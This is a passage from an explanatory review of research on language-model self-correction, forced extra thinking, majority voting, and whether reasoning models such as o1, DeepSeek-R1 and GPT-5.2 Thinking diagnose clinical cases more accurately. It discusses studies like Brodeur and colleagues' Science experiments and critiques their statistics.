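To repair an answer, a model has to identify a possible error and then find a better answer. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) measured these two steps separately in a system that checks a model's claims against reference data. The model initially got 22% of molecular formulas wrong. The system flagged 82% of these errors and supplied the correct values, and the model then repaired 97% of the flagged errors. The overall repair rate was therefore 0.82 × 0.97, or about 80%, which predicts that 4.5% of the formulas would still be wrong, compared with the 4% observed.

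If the system had only flagged the errors, the model would have had to find the right formula itself. Its chance of doing so is close to zero for a rare compound it never learned. The same presumably applies to a rare disease, because telling the model that its diagnosis is wrong doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

On multiple-choice questions, telling a model that its answer is wrong also rules out one option. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports an experiment in which five models were told only whether their first answer to a four-option question was right. Compared with ordinary self-reflection, this raised accuracy by between 1.1 points, for DeepSeek-R1, and 7.4 points, for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But a model told that its answer is wrong can guess among the other three options and be right a third of the time, so a modest gain is weak evidence that it found the flaw in its reasoning.

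### What has changed since 2023

This problem affected early research on self-correction. Several papers had reported large gains, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) showed that some of them had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. That makes d zero, because the model never revises a right answer. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on a set of everyday multiple-choice questions. Each question had five options and the model got up to two more attempts, so guessing at random among the remaining options would have fixed half of its errors and raised its accuracy to about 88%.

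Without the answer key, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of revision. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant, and that asking the model to look for problems pushed it to switch answers. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% (191 right answers) to 91.5% (183) after one round, and to 89.0% after a second. Reitich calculates that in the first round GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, while it had only nine wrong answers to correct.

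Newer models do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked models from several developers to revise their answers without outside help. Average accuracy across the models rose on every benchmark. The results for one model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, show that the size of the gain and the reason for it varied. The repair and spoiling rates are calculated from the counts that Stav and colleagues report.

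| Task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers spoiled (d) | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 60.7% | 58% | 0.7% | 82.9% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning (BBEH) | 42.0% | 27% | 23% | 47.8% |
| Multiple-choice expert questions (HLE) | 16.5% | 19% | 52% | 23.5% |

In the logic puzzles, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. These values are hard to find but straightforward to check, and the model almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the expert questions, it changed more than half of its right answers to wrong ones, though some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses. Its accuracy rose only because so few of its initial answers were right. At the same rates, revision would lower accuracy if initial accuracy were above about 27%.

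Stav and colleagues also had language models rate how easy it is to check answers in each of the BBEH subtasks. Revision tended to help more on subtasks rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). Diagnosis is probably between the logic puzzles and the expert questions in ease of checking. A model can check whether a proposed disease accounts for each finding, but several diseases may pass that check, and it may take another test to tell them apart.

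It isn't clear how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from training. Stav and colleagues used different tasks from Huang and colleagues and did not compare the same model before and after training. The planted-error experiment is more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can improve error recognition. Developers can also train models to revise their answers, and *AhaPro* (2026) describes one such method, SCoRe, which applies reinforcement learning over several turns of self-correction. The same review reports that models correct reasoning errors better when told where the error is, which suggests that locating errors is still part of the difficulty.

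Better models may also make errors that are harder to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors lie in how they set up the problem. In a medical case, miscalculating a dose would be a slip, while treating a heart problem as a lung problem from the start would be a setup error. If this explanation is right, better models have a higher a and a lower r, both of which make revision less worthwhile. A reasoning model may also have caught the easy slips in its trace before answering.

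### Forcing a model to keep thinking

Budget forcing lets an experimenter control backtracking. A reasoning model normally generates a special marker when it has finished thinking. The program running the model replaces this marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues as if it had written the word itself. The program can repeat this any number of times, or cut the reasoning short. "s1: Simple test-time scaling" introduced the method and found that a few extra rounds improved accuracy, while too many sent the model into repetitive loops.

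Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested forced thinking on three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using three sets of mathematics problems. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), normally used 385 tokens per problem and got 82.2% right. With forced thinking, its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. The other models and problem sets showed the same rise and fall. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and sees its value rise by 150%. The model correctly calculated a profit of $70,000 and repeated that answer after 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it changed its answer to a loss of $10,000.

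Researchers call this decline overthinking. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) found it beyond mathematics. They tested two of the same models on five benchmarks, including science questions and a general examination. They allowed between 0 and 100 added rounds of thinking, or as many as would fit. Accuracy peaked at two added rounds and then declined. The peak was about 7% above normal for the smaller model and 9% for the larger, in relative terms.

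In a third experiment, reported in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made five reasoning models continue for 40 more steps on competition mathematics. Two of them, including Alibaba's QwQ, lost accuracy steadily, while the other three improved at first and then fluctuated. Each model changed a wrong answer to a right one in fewer than 10% of cases. The largest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. QwQ did so only 32% of the time, but it often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one.

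Ghosal and colleagues offer one of the two main explanations for the decline. They argue that forced thinking makes a model's answers more scattered. If a model's usual answer is slightly off, a little scatter will produce more correct answers, but a lot will produce mostly wrong ones. They sampled several answers after each added "Wait" and used entropy to measure the scatter. On school mathematics, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as thinking grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. They therefore call the early gains an illusion. That seems too strong, since a model that is right 87% of the time is more useful than one that is right 82% of the time, whatever the cause. The measurements also show only that scatter and accuracy changed together.

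Metel and colleagues suspect that accuracy declines after many rounds because the model has to work from a long record of repetitive and contradictory attempts. They tested a remedy, Min-Seek, that keeps only the question, the first line of thought and the shortest of the added ones available to the model. With at least 100 rounds allowed, the smaller model stayed about 14% above its normal accuracy and the larger at least 9.5% above. This is fairly good evidence that the accumulated text causes much of the decline, because the models still thought for a long time without losing accuracy. It also fits the earlier finding that mistakes in a model's record of past steps make later mistakes more likely.

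These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, most of them distilled, and larger models trained directly by reinforcement learning may tolerate more forced thinking. Budget forcing also differs from a generous thinking budget, which lets the model decide when to stop. Zeng and colleagues studied unforced reasoning by sampling five solutions to each problem and sorting them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest but no more accurate overall, and when a model solved a problem only some of the time, its correct solutions were shorter on average than its incorrect ones. Length may not cause the errors, since a model that has made a mistake may write more while trying to recover.

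### Voting among independent answers

Majority voting avoids the need to recognise errors, because the program only counts answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6. The majority of five is right if three, four or five samples are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time, taking the majority vote of five independent samples raises the chance of a right answer to about 68%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers the chance to about 32%. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often. With more than two options, the right answer only needs to be more common than each of the others. A diagnosis that appears in 40% of samples will usually win if four others split the remaining 60% equally.

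An average accuracy of 60% does not guarantee this gain. If the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, five votes raise its accuracy to 68%. But if it always gets the same six questions in ten right and the other four wrong, voting changes nothing. Real models fall between these extremes because all the samples come from the same network and prompt, and differ only through the random choice of tokens. If the training data never covered a disease, no sample is likely to name it. A finding that misleads the model towards pneumonia will mislead most samples the same way. Agreement among samples therefore shows how strongly the model favors an answer, which is weaker evidence than agreement among physicians who trained in different places. It also doesn't show how the model reached the answer.

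Voting still does well against more elaborate methods that use the same amount of computation. Huang and colleagues compared it with a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions to school mathematics problems, an idea that some medical systems adapt as a panel of simulated physicians. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for debate and 88.2% for voting when each used nine responses. Ghosal and colleagues gave their smallest model about 16,000 tokens per problem, enough for about forty traces of normal length. Voting raised its accuracy by about 10 points, whereas using the same number of tokens on one forced trace lowered it by about 12.

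The gains from voting level off because, with enough samples, the most common answer stops changing. *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was close to this limit at 50 samples. Checking the solutions with a computer algebra program improved results at every number of samples tested and raised the limit. The program could find errors that the samples shared.

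Zeng and colleagues used their finding about length to modify the vote. Their shortest-majority vote gives each answer a score:

score = number of samples with that answer / logarithm of their mean length

The answer with the highest score wins. Suppose pneumonia is the answer in eight samples, with a mean length of 10,000 tokens, and pulmonary embolism is the answer in seven, with a mean length of 3,000. Dividing each count by the natural logarithm of the mean length gives 8 / 9.21 = 0.869 for pneumonia and 7 / 8.01 = 0.874 for pulmonary embolism, so pulmonary embolism wins. With six samples instead of seven, it would lose, even though its reasoning is less than a third as long. Because the logarithm grows slowly, length usually matters only when the vote is close.

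The rule's improvement over ordinary voting is modest, though Zeng and colleagues call it substantial. With 16 samples on competition mathematics, three of the five models gained between 0.9 and 2.2 points, and the other two lost less than half a point. The rule is more useful with only two samples, where an ordinary vote cannot settle a disagreement but this rule picks the shorter solution. In that setting, four of the five models gained between about 1.5 and 4 points. The rule would worsen the results of a model whose longer solutions tend to be better.

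Studies disagree on whether parallel scaling is generally the better use of computation. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), majority voting beat sequential revision and several other methods on mathematics and science questions, for both reasoning and ordinary models, although the sequential results were noisy because they came from single runs. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a successor of s1 needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy in mathematics when it extended one chain by budget forcing than when it used voting. Voting could still reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster, because the samples run at the same time. In medicine, the better choice seems to depend on the model and the difficulty of the questions.

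## Do reasoning models diagnose complete cases better?

A complete case includes all the available information about a patient from the start, so the solver only has to interpret the findings and name the disease. If a chain of thought helps with this, a model should diagnose such cases better with one than without one.

The most prominent study of a reasoning model in medicine is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). It reports six experiments with OpenAI's o1 series. Five tested an early version, o1-preview, on written cases, and the sixth tested the finished o1 on the records of real emergency patients.

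### Written cases

The first experiment used 143 clinicopathological conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2021 and September 2024. Two internists graded each differential diagnosis from 0 to 5 on the Bond scale, where 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis and 4 means it contains something very close. They agreed on 84% of cases. o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%, roughly the range of true rates that fit the data) and ranked it first in 52%.

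An earlier study had tested GPT-4 on 70 of these conferences. o1-preview listed an exact or very close diagnosis in 62 of them (88.6%), and GPT-4 in 51 (72.9%). If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. o1-preview did better on 17 cases, GPT-4 did better on 5, and they did equally well on the other 48.

o1-preview may have been trained on some of these cases, because its training data run to October 2023. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between cases published before that date (79.8% correct) and after it (73.5%). The percentages imply that only 34 cases were published after it. With so few, the data are consistent with accuracy on the older cases being anywhere from 23 points higher to 10 points lower, so this comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect of memorisation. All 70 cases in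 the comparison with GPT-4 were published in 2021 and 2022, before o1-preview's cutoff. GPT-4 is older and had probably been trained on fewer of them.

The researchers also asked o1-preview which test to order next. It chose the right test in 87.5% of 136 cases, judged against what the physicians in each case had done, and in another 11% its plan would have helped. This part of the study had no comparison group.

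The second experiment graded the write-up more than the diagnosis. It used 20 teaching cases with four stages each, for a total of 80 responses. Each response was graded on a ten-point scale for how well a clinician documents their reasoning. o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians, who have completed their training, and 16 of 72 for residents, who have not. o1-preview therefore writes thorough notes, but the scale doesn't show whether the written reasons led to the diagnosis. A physician may also consider a disease without writing it down.

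On the same teaching cases, the researchers also measured what share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses each solver listed at the first stage. These are diagnoses so dangerous that a clinician should consider them even when they are unlikely. o1-preview's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the figure for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents. Only 18 cases had any such diagnosis, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

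The third experiment used five cases to test decisions about what to do next for the patient. Median scores were 89% for o1-preview, 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians using GPT-4, and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. o1-preview's estimated lead was 41 points over GPT-4 (confidence interval 28.7 to 53.4) and 48.4 points over physicians using conventional resources (38.3 to 58.5). However, these questions concern treatment and management rather than diagnosis, and five cases are limited evidence about either.

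The fourth experiment used six diagnostic cases from a landmark 1994 study. Researchers have kept the cases unpublished so that neither people nor models can learn the answers. o1-preview's median score was 97% and GPT-4's was 92%. Physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with conventional resources. None of the differences was statistically significant. o1-preview's estimated lead was 4.4 points over GPT-4 (confidence interval −19.0 to 27.7) and 20.2 points over physicians with conventional resources (−0.4 to 40.9). These cases are the best protected against memorisation in the study, and they show no clear benefit from the newer model. However, GPT-4's score left only eight points to gain, and six cases were too few to detect a gain of that size.

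In the fifth experiment, o1-preview estimated the probability of disease before and after a test in five primary-care cases, which 553 practitioners had also answered. It was only modestly more accurate than GPT-4 overall, but clearly more accurate on one case about reduced blood flow to the heart.

### Emergency patients

For the last experiment, the researchers randomly selected patients whom a Boston hospital had admitted from its emergency room, leaving 76 after exclusions. The reasoning model o1, the non-reasoning model GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five diagnoses at each of three points in the patient's stay, using only the text recorded by then. A program put all the lists into the same format, and two other physicians graded them without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the number of patients for whom the list contained the exact diagnosis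 or a very close one, calculated from the published percentages.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed nine more patients than the better physician did, and by admission its lead was two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages. o1 also did better than GPT-4o overall. That comparison is more direct evidence about reasoning than the comparison with physicians, but o1 and GPT-4o are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

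The gap may have narrowed partly because the notes could already contain a likely diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe the records in more detail in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the same study. By admission, the records included the treating doctors' own assessment and plan, and even the triage record had a field for the presumptive diagnosis. The experiment therefore tests how well a solver gives a second opinion on other people's notes, which is useful but easier than diagnosing a patient from scratch.

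The blinding worked well. Both graders usually said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a person or a model, and one guessed correctly 15% of the time and the other 3%. However, they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion. Errors in blinded grading shouldn't favour either side, but they make a lead of a few patients less certain.

### Are the comparisons with physicians fair?

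In the experiments on written cases, Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview cases from earlier studies and compared its results with the physicians' scores from those studies. The physicians were study volunteers and may have put in less effort than they would for a patient. Graders who score only the new answers may also be stricter or more lenient than the original graders, and they know that they are grading a model. The risk of biased or inconsistent grading is probably smallest in the comparison with GPT-4 on the conference cases, because the two graders of o1-preview, Kanjee and Rodman, also co-wrote the GPT-4 study.

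The emergency experiment avoids these problems but compares o1 with only two physicians. Their scores differed by about nine points at the second and third stages, so a third physician might well have matched o1 or scored far below it. Both physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and neither could see or question the patient.

Another objection is that a list of diagnoses can score well even when its first entry is wrong. On the 143 conference cases, the same o1-preview answers were right 52% of the time if only the first diagnosis counts, 78.3% if the correct diagnosis may appear anywhere on the list, and 97.9% if helpful suggestions count too. In one case, a patient was infected with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. o1-preview named anthrax as the most likely diagnosis and put the correct infection third, but the list still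 received full marks. A physician who acted on the first entry would have pursued the wrong disease. A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, but each extra entry may also mean another test for the patient. The emergency experiment limited lists to five diagnoses, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The solvers worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also look at scans and notice how distressed a patient seems. Many of the written cases had been tidied up for teaching, which may inflate a model's results. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency staff mostly have to decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them. They also note that the newer model showed no robust improvement on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the six landmark cases. The title of the earlier version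 called the model's performance "superhuman", and the *Science* version dropped the word. In SAN's news report on the study, *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*, Rodman said that nobody should conclude from it that doctors are unnecessary.

### What differs between o1 and GPT-4

The physicians' scores can't show whether thinking helped o1, and the comparison with GPT-4 can do so only in part. The gap between the two models has two components:

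o1 with thinking − GPT-4 = (o1 with thinking − o1 without thinking) + (o1 without thinking − GPT-4)

On the 70 conference cases, o1 scored 15.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4. That gap combines the effect of test-time reasoning with the effects of newer training data, 18 months of general progress and different post-training, the stage that turns a raw network into a usable assistant. Nobody can measure the effect of reasoning separately, because o1 has no setting that switches its thinking off. Thinking could account for nearly all of the 15.7 points or for very few of them.

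Testing more models doesn't remove this difficulty. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, gave 29 standard cases to 21 models. Grok 4 and other models built for reasoning scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, but it was also a small, inexpensive model from an earlier generation. The models were consistently weakest at producing a differential diagnosis and did better at naming the final diagnosis.

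Price can also confound comparisons between models with and without reasoning. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) tested ten models on hospital patients and notes that it compared high-end reasoning models with cheap models without reasoning. Across all ten, better diagnoses tended to come with better written justifications (rank correlation 0.85). The paper takes this as evidence against superficial pattern-matching. But the correlation would look much the same if a model recognised the disease at once and then wrote a sound textbook case for it.

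The largest such comparison in a single specialty, *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested models on seven tasks using 1,173 reports from three Chinese hospitals. Among the 24 open models, the 18 with reasoning outperformed the 6 without it on six of the tasks. Only two of the seven tasks resemble diagnosis. In these, the model reads a description of the scan and assigns a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast lesion is. Biopsies supplied the correct answer for 189 of the 316 reports in these two tasks, so the answer key is more reliable than one based on expert opinion alone.

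The reasoning models consistently did better, but this may be partly because they are newer on average. The models came out between December 2024 and April 2026, and the newest open ones had the highest combined scores. Developers added reasoning to more of their models over that period, so the reasoning group probably contains more of the recent ones. Even with reasoning, the models were worse than six ultrasound physicians at assigning BI-RADS categories on a subset of 210 reports, though expert graders preferred the models' assessments of treatment and recommendations for follow-up.

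Post-training can change how much thinking appears to help, even within one family of models. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes further medical training of Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT. Before that training, thinking raised the model's score by 0.85 points on the hard section of HealthBench, a set of health conversations scored against physicians' criteria. The developers then trained one version with thinking and another without it, and the gap grew to 9.61 points. Most of that gap appeared during training, so comparing only the finished versions could overstate the benefit of thinking itself. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the same training raised scores more for the version without thinking.

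### Recall and cases in prenatal diagnosis

Thinking can improve a score only where a model still makes mistakes. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for those mistakes using 125 questions from the exam that Chinese doctors must pass to carry out prenatal ultrasound screening. They compared ChatGPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4 with a chief physician who had over 15 years of experience and an attending physician who had five to eight.

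The models correctly answered 90% to 95% of the single-fact questions and 94% to 100% of the questions that required matching related concepts. On 20 questions that each described a patient, they scored 60% to 70%, while the chief physician scored 95%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but can't yet integrate it well enough to reason on their own.

Other results from the same exam make this conclusion less certain. The attending physician got 65% of the 20 patient questions right, about the same as the models. The models also scored between 89% and 96% on 47 questions in linked sets, where successive questions add new information about a patient. Guo and colleagues describe these sets as requiring sustained reasoning, so a general weakness in reasoning should have appeared there too. The 20 patient questions may have covered difficult topics, and with so few of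 them, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 81%. The study also didn't vary how much the models thought, so it can't show whether more thinking would have closed the gap with the chief physician.

### Closer pairs on hospital records

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its general model V3 are more closely matched than o1 and GPT-4 because they were built on the same base network. They differ mainly in their post-training and in whether they think before they answer. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested both, along with five versions of OpenAI's models, on patient records from ten Chinese hospitals.

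The models had to diagnose each patient from the admission note, which a doctor writes when a patient enters the ward, with the diagnosis removed. The answer key was the original diagnosis, which specialists had checked and sometimes corrected. Of 50 records in 14 specialties, 47 had an admission note good enough to use. Two physicians from the relevant specialty graded each answer without knowing which model had written it, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A correct and complete answer earned full marks.

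R1 earned full marks on 30 of the 47 cases (64%) and V3 on 28 (60%). In Microsoft's Copilot, GPT-4o earned full marks on 30 cases with reasoning and on 21 (45%) without it. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini earned full marks on 26 cases and GPT-4o on 25. A version of o3-mini set to reason more did no better than GPT-4o. The differences among the seven versions were not statistically significant (P = .14). If all seven were equally good, differences at least this large would arise about 14% of the time.

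A sample of 47 cases can detect only large differences. Only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. If there were 14 such cases and R1 and V3 were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 2 about 1% of the time. To pass the usual 5% threshold, R1 would have needed to get at least 12 of the 14 right, a lead of ten cases or 21 percentage points. It led by two cases, or about 4 percentage points. If one model was right and the other wrong in one case in five, a study would need more than 800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size.

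The nine-case lead in Copilot is larger, but it is the widest gap among the 21 possible pairs of seven versions, and with so many pairs, one or two large gaps are likely to appear by luck. A common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of pairs, which gives about 0.24%. Even if the version with reasoning had won every disagreement, nine to none, the probability of a result that one-sided by chance would be 0.39%, which is above the corrected threshold. GPT-4o without reasoning also scored 25 through ChatGPT and 21 through Copilot, a difference of four cases with no change in reasoning. Copilot's two settings may also have run different models, since a product can pass a question to another model when the user asks for deeper thinking.

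So the study neither establishes a benefit nor rules one out. Yang and colleagues interpret their results as showing a marginal advantage for reasoning models. They suggest that developers have mainly optimised these models for fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

The models' mistakes also suggest why thinking might help only a little with hospital records. Across all seven versions, 136 answers earned partial marks, and about half of these were incomplete. A model might recognise acute heart failure, for instance, but leave out the patient's high blood pressure. In another third, the answer went further than the evidence supported, such as naming a specific type of ovarian tumour when the record showed only a benign one. A long chain of inference won't necessarily prevent either mistake. Every answer that earned no marks contained a faulty inference, as when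 a model diagnosed a pregnancy outside the womb in a patient whose pregnancy had ended in the womb. The reasoning models made fewer errors of this kind, but wholly wrong answers were rare even without reasoning, and GPT-4o through Copilot had the most, with three.

### The same model with thinking on and off

The most direct evidence comes from models that can answer the same question with and without thinking. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 Instant with GPT-5.2 Thinking on 193 five-option questions from a sample paper for the first part of a British exam for hospital doctors. Many of the questions describe a patient. The researchers submitted every question to each model three times, in a new conversation each time.

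Instant and Thinking each made 579 attempts. Instant was right in 94.8% of them and Thinking in 97.2%, which reduced the number of wrong answers from 30 to 16. When Diyasena and colleagues counted a question as correct if at least two of the three attempts were right, the modes differed on only seven questions. Thinking was correct on six of these and Instant on one. If the modes were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight (P = .125), so the difference was not significant. An analysis of the individual attempts, which allowed for the repetition of each question, did find a significant advantage for Thinking (P = .014).

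Both analyses are consistent with a modest benefit. Taking the majority of three attempts corrected some of Instant's occasional errors, which left fewer for Thinking to correct. The exam was also too easy to show a large benefit, because Instant's majority answer was wrong on only nine questions. Thinking corrected six of them. OpenAI doesn't disclose how the two modes differ, and they may not run exactly the same network.

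Reviewers who didn't know which mode had produced each answer also classified the errors. Instant's most common errors were misreading the question and choosing a diagnosis because it was familiar. Thinking's errors were more varied, and a larger share involved flawed reasoning. Thinking made only 16 errors, so this is only suggestive, but it agrees with the earlier finding on self-correction that stronger models make fewer errors and the remaining ones are harder to correct.

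Open cases, where the model must name the diagnosis itself, leave more room for improvement. *MamaReason* (2026) tested a clinical language model on 217 pairs of such cases, each with an original and a version with altered details. The model earned credit only if it got both cases in a pair right. This makes it harder to succeed by recognising a familiar case, because an answer that fits the original may not fit the altered version. After training on written examples, the model got 52.1% of the pairs right when it answered directly and 60.8% when it could first reason up to a limit.

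The gain of 8.7 points is about 19 of the 217 pairs. A gain this large would be unlikely to arise by chance unless switching the mode changed the result on more than about 90 pairs. This is the strongest evidence here that thinking itself can improve the diagnosis of complete cases, because the same trained network produced both sets of answers. But it comes from one specialised model, and the automatic grading could be harsh. For example, the grader marked "physiological urinary frequency", a normal effect of pregnancy, as wrong because the expected answer was "normal pregnancy".

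Several other tests switched thinking on and off for medical images. *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Seed1.5-VL, a model from ByteDance, where several of the researchers worked. Thinking made little difference when the models answered questions about radiology images, and Gemini did slightly worse with it on open questions. It helped somewhat more when the models listed the medical concepts in an image or wrote a caption. Thinking also made answers less consistent across three runs of the same yes-or-no questions, lowering consistency by 8.8% for Gemini and 0.84% for Seed.

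*Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy* found that ChatGPT-5's accuracy at identifying structures in radiology images rose from 60.7% in normal mode to 77.6% in thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 gained only 3.0 and 2.1 points. The Gemini figure may not measure the effect of thinking, because its "normal" mode may have involved thinking too. Hong and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of their own study because users couldn't switch its thinking off. Tests like these also depend heavily on how accurately a model reads images, and a model that misreads an image gains little from reasoning about it in text.

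In the on-off comparisons, models diagnosed complete text cases more accurately with thinking on. The gain was a couple of points where the model was already right about 95% of the time, and almost nine points where it was right about half the time. This advantage may not extend to cases that unfold in steps. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), six of seven models submitted less accurate diagnoses with thinking on, and *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) found no consistent gain from the reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

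## Does more thinking help, and on which clinical tasks?

The effect of thinking depends heavily on the task and on how developers trained the model. Researchers have tested this by switching thinking on and off and by varying its length and form, on tasks from licensing exams to hospital notes.

### Larger thinking budgets

*Model and Task-Aware Test-Time Scaling Strategies for Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, by a team at Yonsei University in Seoul, reports the broadest of these experiments. The team tested nine families of text models and eleven families of models that also read images. All were open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Some had medical training, some had reasoning training, and a few had both.

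| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Difficulty, as rated by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Answer yes, no or maybe to a research question, given the abstract of a paper | 500 | Easy |
| MedQA | US licensing exam questions, five options | 1,273 | Intermediate |
| MedBullets | US licensing exam questions, five options | 308 | Intermediate |
| MedXpertQA, text | Expert exam questions, ten options | 2,450 | Difficult |
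| MedCalc-Bench | Calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes | 1,047 | Difficult |
| OmniMedVQA | Short questions about one image, two to four options | 5,000 | Easy |
| MedXpertQA, images | Expert exam questions with one to six images, five options | 2,000 | Difficult |

The team raised the token limit in steps. A model could stop early, but if it reached the limit, the program cut off its reasoning and made it answer. The team told models without training in reasoning to think step by step, so they also wrote a chain of thought. The experiment therefore compares shorter chains with longer ones and has no condition in which models answer directly.

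Models not trained to reason typically stopped after 500 to 1,000 tokens, however large the budget, and their accuracy soon levelled off. Most reasoning models gained little or no accuracy from larger budgets on PubMedQA, but on the harder datasets they generated more tokens and their accuracy rose with the budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss models produced short reasoning traces on PubMedQA and MedQA and long ones on the hardest questions.

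Of the two medical reasoning models, HuatuoGPT-o1 scored well but wrote short traces and gained little from a larger budget, while m1 used much more of the budget and improved substantially. On the text version of MedXpertQA, the 32-billion-parameter m1 overtook larger models as the budget grew. The Yonsei team attributes the difference to the models that generated the training examples, GPT-4o for HuatuoGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1 for m1. This is plausible, although HuatuoGPT-o1's reinforcement learning could also have shortened its traces.

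A larger token budget can help a model reach a better conclusion or simply let it finish. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, saw the second effect in Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which often ran out of room partway through their reasoning when limited to 256 tokens. Some of the improvement in the Yonsei experiment may likewise come from no longer interrupting the model's reasoning. A model that normally answers at once would not be harmed by such interruptions.

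The benchmarks rated easy and hard also differ in the type of task. PubMedQA supplies the evidence in the abstract, so it mostly tests reading, while MedXpertQA requires the model to recall expert knowledge and choose among ten options. The lack of gains on PubMedQA could be due to the type of task as much as to its ease.

On MedCalc-Bench, medical models generally scored lower than general ones, though larger thinking budgets still helped. A typical question gives a patient's notes and asks for a number, and a decimal answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. Scoring well requires careful arithmetic, and the Yonsei team suggests that medical training concentrates on other skills.

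Most of the models that read images did not write more when given a larger token budget. Larger budgets helped a few of them on the difficult image set, including Alibaba's QVQ and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma, but the gains were smaller than on text. QVQ scored higher on the difficult image set than on the easy one. It sometimes answered easy questions by saying it could not see the image, while the difficult questions often included enough text for it to infer the answer without the image. A better score on image questions can therefore come from better reasoning about the accompanying text.

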